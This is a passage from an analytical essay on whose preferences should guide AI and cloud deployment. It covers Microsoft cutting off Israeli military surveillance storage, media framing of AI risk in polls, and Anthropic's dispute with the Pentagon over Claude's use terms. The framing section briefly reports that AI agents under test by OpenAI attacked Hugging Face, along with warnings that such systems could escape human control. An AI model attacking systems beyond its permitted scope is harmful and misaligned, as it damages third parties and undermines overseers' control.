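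Microsoft presumably had many of those records in May. The reporters had told it what to look for, and in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) thanked the *Guardian* for information that the company could not have obtained itself. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (Institute for Human Rights and Business, 2026) gives an explanation less favorable to Microsoft, suggesting that the first review failed partly because the best-informed employees in Israel disclosed the least.

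### What Microsoft switched off

On 25 September 2025 Smith told employees that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the ministry. He cited the company's standard terms, saying "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians". Microsoft later said outright that some of the ministry's use had "violated our terms of service", in a reply included in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*.

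Smith said the decision would not affect Microsoft's work on Israel's cybersecurity. Microsoft's final report of June 2026, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, confirms that the company still provides the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation. Microsoft has not named the subscriptions it disabled, and a translation service can work on recordings stored elsewhere, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft's remaining products still help the army process Palestinians' calls.

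The inquiry also led to changes in Microsoft's Israeli office. Globes reported in May 2026 that the office's head, Alon Haimovich, had left after investigators from headquarters questioned whether local managers had been open about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Microsoft put the office under its French subsidiary until it appointed a new head in August.

### Israel's answer and the move to other providers

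An Israeli military spokesperson told the reporters that the army's agreements with companies were "regulated and legally supervised", and that it acted under international law to counter terrorism and protect the state and its citizens. After publication, the spokesperson said Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. That is hard to believe, since Microsoft had said in May that it sold cloud services to Israel's defence ministry, and its lawyers later found records of the data storage.

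The archive probably survived. It had left Microsoft's platform by the end of August 2025, and intelligence sources said the military planned to move it to Amazon Web Services, according to a *Guardian* report excerpted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. Amazon did not answer when the newspaper asked whether it knew of the plan, and nobody has publicly confirmed that the calls were moved there. The military's broader shift away from Microsoft is clear. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) relays a Globes report that defence units have moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry wants a smaller contract with Microsoft when the current one ends in late 2026. Bianet's *İşgali dijitalleştirmek* summarizes a June 2026 report by the research group Who Profits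 that Amazon's servers stored information from mass surveillance in Gaza. In November the *Guardian* reported that the military had also used Amazon's facial recognition on Palestinians and had told the company so, according to Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026).

For the people in the recordings, Microsoft's refusal may therefore have changed little except the location of the servers. It might even have reduced their legal protection. European data protection law covers people regardless of nationality, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained about the archive to Ireland's data regulator (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*). Israel's Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that foreign courts might restrict cloud services to Israel on human rights grounds. Amazon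 and Google, which won the government's main cloud contract, agreed to build data centres inside Israel, beyond the reach of regulators like Ireland's.

### An electorate that includes only one side

Israel's government can claim a mandate for its security policy, because Israelis elect it and can remove it. Many of them have a great deal at stake, since some would die in attacks that the archive might prevent. But a Palestinian who dies in an airstrike, or goes to prison because of an old phone call, has at least as much at stake. Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza cannot vote in Israeli elections, even if they live near Hebron, a mile from an Israeli settler who can. So even if an election result shows that Israelis are willing to accept surveillance of Palestinians, it is not evidence that Palestinians are willing to accept it.

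The all-affected principle covers everyone whose calls are in the archive, along with the Israelis the archive protects. The all-subjected principle covers only the people bound by the state's rules. It would give a say to Palestinians in the West Bank, who live under Israeli military orders, need Israeli permits to travel and can face trial in military courts, and so are bound by those rules as fully as Israel's citizens are. Gaza was harder to classify before October 2023, because Israel controlled most of its borders and airspace but had withdrawn its soldiers and settlers in 2005. Since October 2023, the Israeli army has ruled parts of Gaza directly.

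Suppose a woman in Chicago phones her brother in Nablus every Sunday. Her voice is in the archive too, and an analyst may read a transcript of what she said about her marriage. Israel's surveillance affects her, but Israel gives her no orders, so under the all-subjected principle she has no claim to a say, though her brother does. That seems right for deciding who should vote on military rule, but wrong for deciding whose objections Microsoft should consider, since the company stores recordings of both siblings and governs neither.

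The all-subjected principle, read strictly, may exclude even the brother, as it excluded the stroke patient in the ambulance case, because recording a call does not command anyone to do anything. He is subjected because soldiers can act on the recording. The all-affected principle therefore fits better for a company deciding whether to store the calls, as it does under Erman's division.

Both principles weaken one argument for deferring to Israel, though neither requires Microsoft to do whatever Palestinians want. A company that overrides San Franciscans' objections can tell them that their own state approved the cars and that they can vote its government out. Microsoft could not tell the brother in Nablus the same, because he cannot vote in Israeli elections.

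### Rights when nobody can ask

Microsoft would have struggled to find out what Palestinians thought of the archive. Before August 2025, a pollster could not have asked about it without revealing it. Afterwards, people who suspected that the army was recording their calls would have had good reason to be careful if a stranger phoned to ask their opinion of the army. The Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, had not held a parliamentary election since 2006, so its officials' views were poor evidence of what people wanted.

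Human rights standards offer a substitute because they protect interests that nearly everyone has, and a company can apply them without counting anyone's preferences. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Israel has ratified, prohibits arbitrary interference with a person's privacy. Israel disputes that the treaty applies in the occupied territories, but the International Court of Justice has held that it does. The law of occupation similarly limits what an occupying army may do to the population, though it has never required the army to give them a vote. It permits security measures that the war makes necessary, so it doesn't rule out all surveillance.

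Rights have an advantage over votes here, because they would still protect Palestinians if Israel let them vote and the majority outvoted them. But a right is an imperfect guide to what people want. Palestinians use Al-Munaseq, an Israeli app that runs on Azure, to apply for permits to work, visit family or reach a hospital. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, which five rights groups signed, criticizes the app for collecting far more data than a permit requires. If Microsoft switched the app off, it would stop contributing to that intrusion, but a man who needs a permit for his daughter's chemotherapy next week might beg the company not to. Microsoft cannot work out how to weigh his request from the right to privacy alone, and somebody would have to ask people like him what they want.

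Under Principle 18 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company assessing its effects on human rights should meaningfully consult the groups it may affect. Where it can't consult them directly, the official commentary recommends consulting credible independent experts, including human rights defenders and others from civil society. Microsoft says it follows these principles and regularly consults "vulnerable populations or their trusted representatives."

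Microsoft describes no such consultation in its account of this investigation. It does say that it reviewed the suspension with the ministry and let officials argue that their use had been legitimate. It was fair to hear the customer, but the ministry already had lawyers and a contract, while the people in the recordings had neither. Microsoft could have interviewed Palestinians without opening any files. The rights groups asked Microsoft whether it had engaged with those affected or with experts on their behalf, and requested an answer by 15 May 2026. The final report, published three weeks after that date, does not answer the question.

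### Advocates, reporters and employees

One of the five groups that signed the letter, 7amleh, is a Palestinian digital rights organization. Because it can speak in Arabic with people who trust it, it can learn things that Microsoft's lawyers in Washington cannot. But it is unelected, and the letter's demands are broad. They include ending relationships with any Israeli government body where Microsoft's business contributes to grave abuses, which could cover the permit app. A company should take such groups' evidence seriously without assuming that all Palestinians agree with their remedy.

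Journalists did more than anyone to change Microsoft's conduct. But they mainly supplied facts about the system, and their key sources were Israeli officers and Microsoft insiders. That was enough to establish a probable harm. It did not tell the company what the people harmed wanted it to do about the permit app, the translation service or the data already in Dutch storage. Some might have wanted Microsoft to preserve the archive as evidence for a court before letting the army remove it. (Access Now's letter says that Microsoft allegedly helped with the transfer.)

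The employees' influence is harder to measure. The Institute for Human Rights and Business credits outside journalism and the legal review rather than internal criticism. That probably understates what staff did, because the reporters relied on Microsoft sources and leaked documents, and months of protest had made the subject difficult to ignore. Employees also have power that Palestinians lack, because the company needs their work and its managers see them in person. But they volunteered to speak for Palestinians, and the most vocal may not represent either their colleagues or the Palestinians themselves. A year after the encampment, its organizers were still demanding that Microsoft cut all ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

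Microsoft's reforms give employees a stronger channel for raising concerns. In its final report, the company promises closer review of national security contracts before signing, periodic reviews of its policies, clearer guidance for staff, better oversight of security clearances and a portal where employees can report concerns anonymously. None of these measures gives Palestinians a way to complain, although under Principle 29 of the same UN document, companies should provide or join a grievance process for people they may harm. Such a process would have been useless while the archive was secret, but it would help now. It would also help people who use the permit app, since they know it exists.

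### Whether a company can judge a security service

The most obvious objection to Microsoft's decision is that the company could not know how valuable the archive was. Unlike Unit 8200, Microsoft doesn't know which attacks the unit stopped. If the suspension left a gap in surveillance that let a bomber through, Israeli ministers would face the voters and perhaps a commission of inquiry, but Microsoft's executives would not be accountable to anyone in Israel. The objection is strong against a company that claims to have weighed Israeli lives against Palestinian privacy and decided that privacy mattered more.

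Microsoft made a more modest judgement. It had to establish that the army was storing the calls of a whole population, which it could infer from the volume of storage and its own correspondence. It did not have to decide whether any particular suspect was dangerous. Microsoft's rule would not obviously forbid a cloud service that held only suspects' calls. Smith wrote that Microsoft is "not a government or a country" but a company that decides what to sell. A foreign army's wish to buy something does not oblige anyone to supply it. (Refusing one's own government is riskier, as Anthropic would discover.)

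Basing the decision on the terms of service still has a drawback, because the terms are a contract between Microsoft and the ministry, and Palestinians are not a party to it. If Microsoft deleted the clause on mass surveillance next year, it would lose its stated reason for refusing, though the surveillance would affect the people recorded just as much. A company that believes it owes those people something should say so, because then changing its terms would not release it from that obligation.

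### A rule enforced by newspapers

Critics can also call the refusal arbitrary. Microsoft acted against one Israeli army unit after a leak, but it has customers in many countries whose intelligence officers don't talk to reporters. Israelis may reasonably ask why their army lost a service that another state's police might still be using in the same way. Palestinians may ask why translation for the same ministry was acceptable. Globes describes Microsoft as less accommodating to security forces than Amazon or Google, and Microsoft has lost business in Israel to its competitors.

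The treatment is unequal, but that is a poor reason to restore the service. Microsoft bans mass surveillance for every customer, so the fault lies in how it finds violations. When it waits for the press to report them, a state can escape the ban by keeping better secrets or jailing the people who reveal them, and such states are likely to treat the people they watch worse.

Microsoft could correct much of this without reading anyone's files. Because it bills for storage, it knows when an intelligence agency's audio archive grows from a size consistent with recording thousands of suspects to one consistent with recording a population. Before signing a contract, it could ask every such agency whom it intends to record and write the answer into the contract. It could ask again when the agency's storage use no longer fits that answer, and deny storage to any agency that refuses to answer, even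 if the press has not reported on it.

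## How media framing changes what people say they want

The journalists who exposed the Israeli army's archive gave Microsoft new information. News coverage can also change what people say they want without telling them anything new. A company or regulator that weighs public preferences therefore needs to know whether a different headline would have changed people's answers.

A framing effect is a change in stated preference caused by how the options are described when the facts stay the same. In the best-known demonstration, from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of participants. When other participants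 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

### What coverage does to an answer

News stories mostly affect what people say they want by bringing some considerations to mind and leaving others out. When a pollster calls, someone who has just read about a blind woman riding alone in a robotaxi will think of independence, while someone who has read about a robotaxi blocking a fire engine will think of burning houses, though neither person's values have changed.

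People are easier to sway on questions they have thought little about, and many still haven't thought much about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on surveys in which people in five countries ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) note that AI has not strongly polarized politics in advanced democracies, so most people can't simply adopt their party's answer.

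Coverage also changes which risks seem likely. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example (the availability heuristic). Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that Adam Raine's death leads people to think such cases are more common than they may be. They report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about AI and suicide appeared in late August 2025. This effect seems stronger when stories are vivid. In an experiment described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, people were slightly more concerned after reading about an identifiable victim than about statistical ones, and vividness accounted for about two-thirds of the difference.

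A story can change whom people blame. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar found in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) that television reports about individual poor people led viewers to hold the poor responsible for poverty, while reports about general trends led them to blame society. Similarly, a story about a boy who hid his chatbot from his parents may lead readers to question the parents, while a story about how the chatbot's company keeps users talking may lead them to question the company. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, and rarely connected the danger with politics.

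### How attention feeds on itself

Few people experience a new hazard directly. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Roger Kasperson, Slovic and several colleagues described how news of a hazard passes through scientists, officials, reporters, campaigners and friends, each of whom strengthens some parts of the message and weakens others. The public's response then has further effects, such as lost sales and new laws, which can exceed the original damage. The process can also make a danger seem smaller. An injury to a pedestrian may get two lines in a local paper if a human was driving, but it makes national news if the car was a robotaxi.

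In 1999, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how attention to a claim can sustain itself through an "availability cascade", in which people hear the claim often, find it more plausible as a result, and repeat it. Some repeat it because they assume that others know something. Others repeat it or hide their doubts to win approval. If a thousand people then tell a pollster that AI is dangerous, they may have each judged the risk independently, or most may be repeating the judgements of a few.

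A 2026 story about AI safety grew into one about rivalry between the United States and China. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 8 September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that such systems could escape human control. Social Europe (2026) recounts what followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for stronger safeguards. President Trump rejected new guardrails as a gift to China, and Chinese officials described Amodei's proposal as an American attempt to contain their country.

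By September, two months after the attack, much of the new coverage was about what prominent people had said about one another. Each of them also described the problem differently, as a loss of control, a matter of pace, a race or a containment plan. But the alarm was more than repetition. Coxon and Amodei had seen the technology from the inside, so their alarm was some evidence of danger, and more people may have been worried in September than in June because they had learned something. A September poll could not distinguish them from people who were repeating what they had heard.

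### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics believe one alarming frame crowds out other concerns. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public assesses risk, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

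Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about AI as an existential threat, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results. All participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

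Participants who read the extinction stories rated AI as more capable of causing extinction, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the stories affected ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, corrected for the researchers' many comparisons.

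| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction stories distracted people from immediate harms, the changes should be negative. Only one is, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. That study's figures imply a standard error of about 0.15 points, so a true fall of more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

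These experiments are good evidence that people can worry about both dangers, but they do not fully answer the critics. A participant can rate both dangers equally high, while a parliament with time for only one debate has to choose between them. The experiments could not measure effects on legislators' time or research budgets. They also tested responses to only five headlines, and years of coverage might have a larger effect.

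An author can frame even a careful result when announcing it. Hoes wrote on social media that people prioritize current threats over "sci-fi doom". The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the finding but objects to that phrase because it belittles one of the two concerns the study compared.

### Messages chosen for their power

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which descriptions of AI risk would make people act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall.

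The wording still mattered within a theme. The mental health messages scored poorly mainly because of one about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. Without that message, people picked the theme's messages as best about as often as worst.

A ranking compares messages only with each other, so it cannot show that any of them changed anyone's mind. A message about extinction could come last and still raise concern, as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did. The researchers who ran the ranking study also worked for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, and were looking for ways to build support for regulation.

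Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children partly because this could create political demand for measures against AI risks in general, including catastrophic ones. Such a campaign could make later polls harder to interpret. If it works, a mother may sign a petition because she is afraid of what a chatbot will do to her son, and a legislator may count her signature as support for testing whether models can build weapons, which she may well support but was never asked about.

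### When the scenario changes, not just the wording

Some shifts in opinion that look like framing effects are reasonable responses to different facts. A survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, reported by Social Europe, asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers. It described three situations: job losses that did not increase firms' profits, job losses that did, and job losses accompanied by new jobs.

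Support for strict rules was highest when the job losses brought no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when there were new jobs. The scenario affected people's answers at least as much as their ideology did. When the scenario included new jobs, the average preferred level of regulation fell below "moderate" in every political group except the left, where it was close to moderate.

These respondents were consistent. A job loss that comes with new work elsewhere differs from one that benefits nobody, and a sensible person may want different rules for each. But when pollsters ask only about "AI that replaces workers", respondents have to imagine the rest, and they will probably imagine whatever they last read. A developer that cites such a poll should find out which scenario its product resembles, because respondents were judging the effects they had in mind.

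### The race with China

Politicians often describe AI as a race between the United States and China. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of the Centre for the Governance of AI's 2019 report on a survey of 2,000 Americans, describes the best-documented experiment on that frame. The experiment compared a control group with three groups that each read a different short news article. The first article said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead and quoted a national security official. The second warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

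Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the country should invest more in military AI by a reported 27%. The speaker or his particular words may explain why the article quoting Hawking did not do the same, or chance may have exaggerated the difference.

The nationalist article had little effect, but this does not show that the race frame is harmless, because everyone in the study, including the control group, had first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". The experiment therefore measured the effect of telling people more about a race they had just heard about. Many Americans also did not accept the frame's implied choice between cooperating with China and investing in military AI. Of those who wanted to cooperate, 29% also wanted more investment in military AI.

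A product's origin may also affect what people say they want. *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (Cheng, 2026) proposes that the same nationalist feelings can lead people to reject foreign AI and support AI made at home. If so, a Chinese and an American company could ask people about identical chatbots and get opposite answers, and those answers would be little evidence of the chatbots' risks.

### Learning and forgetting

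The experiments with news stories mix framing with information. A person who reads that experts have signed a statement about extinction may give a different answer because the headline frightened her or because she had not known about the statement. Hoes and Gilardi's design cannot separate these two effects, though their purpose did not require it. The difference matters a great deal to a developer. If residents object to a product because they read its true error rate in a newspaper, they have better reasons than before, and the company should give their objection more weight.

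A researcher can give everyone the same facts first to find out whether a headline changes people's answers through its framing or through the information in it. If the answers still depend on the headline, the facts are not the cause. If they no longer do, the headline probably mattered because people learned something from it.

Framing effects can also fade with time. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson found in a 2003 study of campaign finance that the effect of a slanted article had disappeared after ten days, and that conversations with people who had read the opposite version eliminated it. But Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby found in a 2018 study of newspaper opinion pieces that much of the change in readers' views remained a month later. The effect of a full argument may last longer than that of a slanted article because the argument gives readers reasons they can remember.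 A poll taken the morning after a disaster is poor evidence for a decision that will bind people for years, and repeating the poll a month later costs little.

### Who gets quoted

Outside experiments, editors and their sources choose the frames that people see. Researchers at the University of Oxford examined 760 British news articles about AI from 2018. A third of the sources they counted came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives.

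That was before ChatGPT, and the tone has since changed. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins as evidence that alarmist coverage often raises existential risk. But coverage can become darker while still relying on the same kinds of speakers. In Social Europe's account of the chain of events of September 2026, everyone involved worked for an AI company, owned one or spoke for a government. The article calls the leading laboratories' safety agenda comparatively narrow.

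The people in the earlier cases seldom appear in such a debate. A newspaper can report accurately on extinction risk for a month without quoting a welfare applicant or a taxi driver, and its readers will then be less likely to think of those people when a pollster calls. A developer should ask affected people directly, since the general public may have heard little about them.

### Filtering preferences before counting them

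One response is to discount preferences that rest on a mistake or an accident of wording. Goodin defended this approach in his 1986 essay *Laundering Preferences*. He argued for screening preferences before anyone counts them, whereas constitutional rights block certain results regardless of what people want. People sometimes want things that they would disown if they were better informed, or that they wish they did not want. Ignoring such a preference can respect the person more than acting on it would. Goodin also thought that public debate helps screen preferences, because people who must defend a demand in front of others tend to drop the reasons they would be ashamed to give.

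Someone has to decide which preferences to discount as products of media framing. An official who dislikes a poll can nearly always find an alarming headline that preceded it and conclude that the public was frightened rather than opposed. The manager of Amsterdam's pilot said the recipients' council had "too much emotion". The city could have dismissed all of the council's views on that ground, but the council had predicted discrimination, and the city's tests found it.

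This objection defeats any filter that lets officials guess what people would want if they knew better. It is much weaker against a filter that gives people the missing fact and asks them again. Asking people for their reasons also helps, because the answers show officials which facts to check. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, asked 488 Germans about using AI for legal advice and for settling disputes. Participants named a wide range of risks and benefits and explained how they weighed them. Officials could correct a participant who was wrong about how often such a system makes errors, but they should not correct one who accepted the error rate and still wanted a human to hear her case.

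Officials should apply the same standard to support as to opposition. If they discount objections that followed a news story about a crash, they should equally discount approval that followed an advertising campaign.

### A test with two descriptions

A regulator can test whether framing changes people's answers without discarding any of them. Suppose it wants to know whether the public supports a three-month delay of the ambulance software. It first gives every participant the same trial results, which cover the time saved in cardiac arrests and the errors with impaired speech. It then asks a random half whether the service should wait three months so that people with impaired speech can test the software. It asks the rest whether the service should spend those three months testing while people in cardiac arrest go on waiting two minutes longer. Each side in the dispute writes one of the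 questions, and the other side may strike out anything false.

Here are two possible results, with invented figures:

| | Support under the first description | Support under the second | Majority for delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 70% | 55% | Under both |
| Result B | 60% | 42% | Only under the first |

Wording shifts the answer by a similar amount in A (15 points) and B (18 points). But in A most people support the delay however the regulator asks, while in B the regulator could get either answer by choosing the wording, so neither side can claim a majority. Before dismissing a poll because framing affects it, one therefore has to know whether the effect is large enough to reverse the result.

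The sample must be big enough to show whether a majority exists. A 55% result has a margin of error of about three points if 1,000 people answer each question, which keeps it above half, but about seven points if only 200 do, so the true figure could be half or less.

Even in result A, the two majorities may include different people. If 30% reject the delay under one description and 45% under the other, as many as 75% could reject it under at least one, leaving only 25% who support it under both. The true share who support it under both is probably much closer to 55%, since a description that stresses the downsides of delay should win over few people who reject it under the other description. The regulator can check by asking the same people the other question a few weeks later.

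Under Result B, the general poll cannot settle the matter, but the company is still not free to do as it likes. It has to rely more on evidence of harm and on what people with impaired speech say. It needs to count their answers separately in any case, because a small group can be firmly opposed while everyone else wavers. People might also give a clearer answer if they had balanced information and time to discuss it.

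Real polls sometimes come close to this test. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might mean giving up the lead to China. An opponent of the rules might have written that question, so majority support in response to it is more convincing than support that appears only when a question mentions safety alone. Readers can make the same comparison between differently worded polls on military AI, a subject in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

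Both descriptions may offer too few options. A pollster told TIME in 2024 that when his surveys offered a third option, development with guardrails, people overwhelmingly chose it. In the ambulance case, a third option might be to use the software immediately but have a dispatcher check every call it ranks as less urgent.

### Governments and companies frame issues too

Governments and pollsters also frame AI for the public. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked whether the public shared this view and called the answer "a resounding yes", because 72% had rated American leadership in AI at six or more on a scale from zero to ten. When Pew Research Center (2026) offered verbal answers instead, 43% called it extremely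 or very important. About 45% of RAND's respondents chose nine or ten. The two surveys were a year apart, but much of the difference between 72% and 43% may come from RAND's decision to count a six as "crucial".

Framing AI as a race with China helps people who want something from government. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Some people who use this frame are sincere, while others want contracts or looser rules. Groups on the other side also commission surveys that support their case. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a poll paid for by a coalition of musicians, actors and writers who regard AI as a threat to their work.

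A government that controls the news can limit what people read about AI as well as how it is framed. An article in Lawfare warns against taking the Chinese public's acceptance of AI at face value, because the debate there does not take place in an open information environment. A company that cites Chinese enthusiasm as consent should ask what criticism of the technology people could have read, and whether they could safely have repeated it to a pollster.

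Expertise does not protect officials from framing either. In a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. They found surgery less attractive when the researchers presented the results as deaths rather than survivals, and the framing swayed physicians about as much as patients. Regulators who discount the public's fear of AI because they attribute it to headlines should test their own approvals for framing effects by having half their reviewers read about the people a product would help and the other half about the people it would harm.

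## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Unlike Microsoft, which had refused a foreign army, Anthropic refused its own government, which responded by declaring the company a national security risk.

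Anthropic was the developer and the Pentagon the deployer. The two uses would put different people at risk. AI surveillance at home would affect Americans, who can at least vote against the government that runs it. Autonomous weapons would mostly endanger people near their targets abroad, along with American troops fighting alongside the weapons. But troops could also die because they lacked such weapons.

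### From contract to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026) sets out the undisputed history. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

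That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include a similar clause. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, interviewed in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), said the dispute grew after reports that the military had used Claude in capturing Venezuela's president.

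Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private production for national defence, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

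Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) appealed to values and reliability and did not mention public opinion. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was more limited. He wrote that they might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough and the Pentagon had declined his offer of joint research to improve them. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so the exception for domestic surveillance would not protect people like the Palestinians in Microsoft's case.

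Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor and offered to help with the handover. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. On 3 March, Hegseth formalized Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon told its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. The Pentagon still used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

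### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. Both statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
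| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September |

Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the first definition. An American company that argues openly about a contract is hard to describe as an adversary plotting sabotage. In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas was interpreting broader statutory language, and he held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority thought the statute concerned what a supplier does to a product, regardless of the supplier's reasons. On that reading, safety training that a company openly discloses can count as a supply chain risk.

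Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Under the majority's ruling, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes both opinions). Trump appointed Katsas and Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas's opinion (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). But party does not fully explain the split, because Henderson is also a Republican appointee.

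The difference in wording means that both courts could be right about their own statute, but it is harder for both to be right about the government's motive. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for its speech, and Lin found that the government had done so. Nobody at the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the argument became public. The penalties came the day after Amodei's statement. In the four-page memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

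The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded instead that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, since he demanded that Anthropic accept a term, not that it stop talking to reporters. But the refusal explains only why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own work, not why the federal housing finance agency also had to stop using it or why a company that sells boots to the army could not use it in its accounts department.

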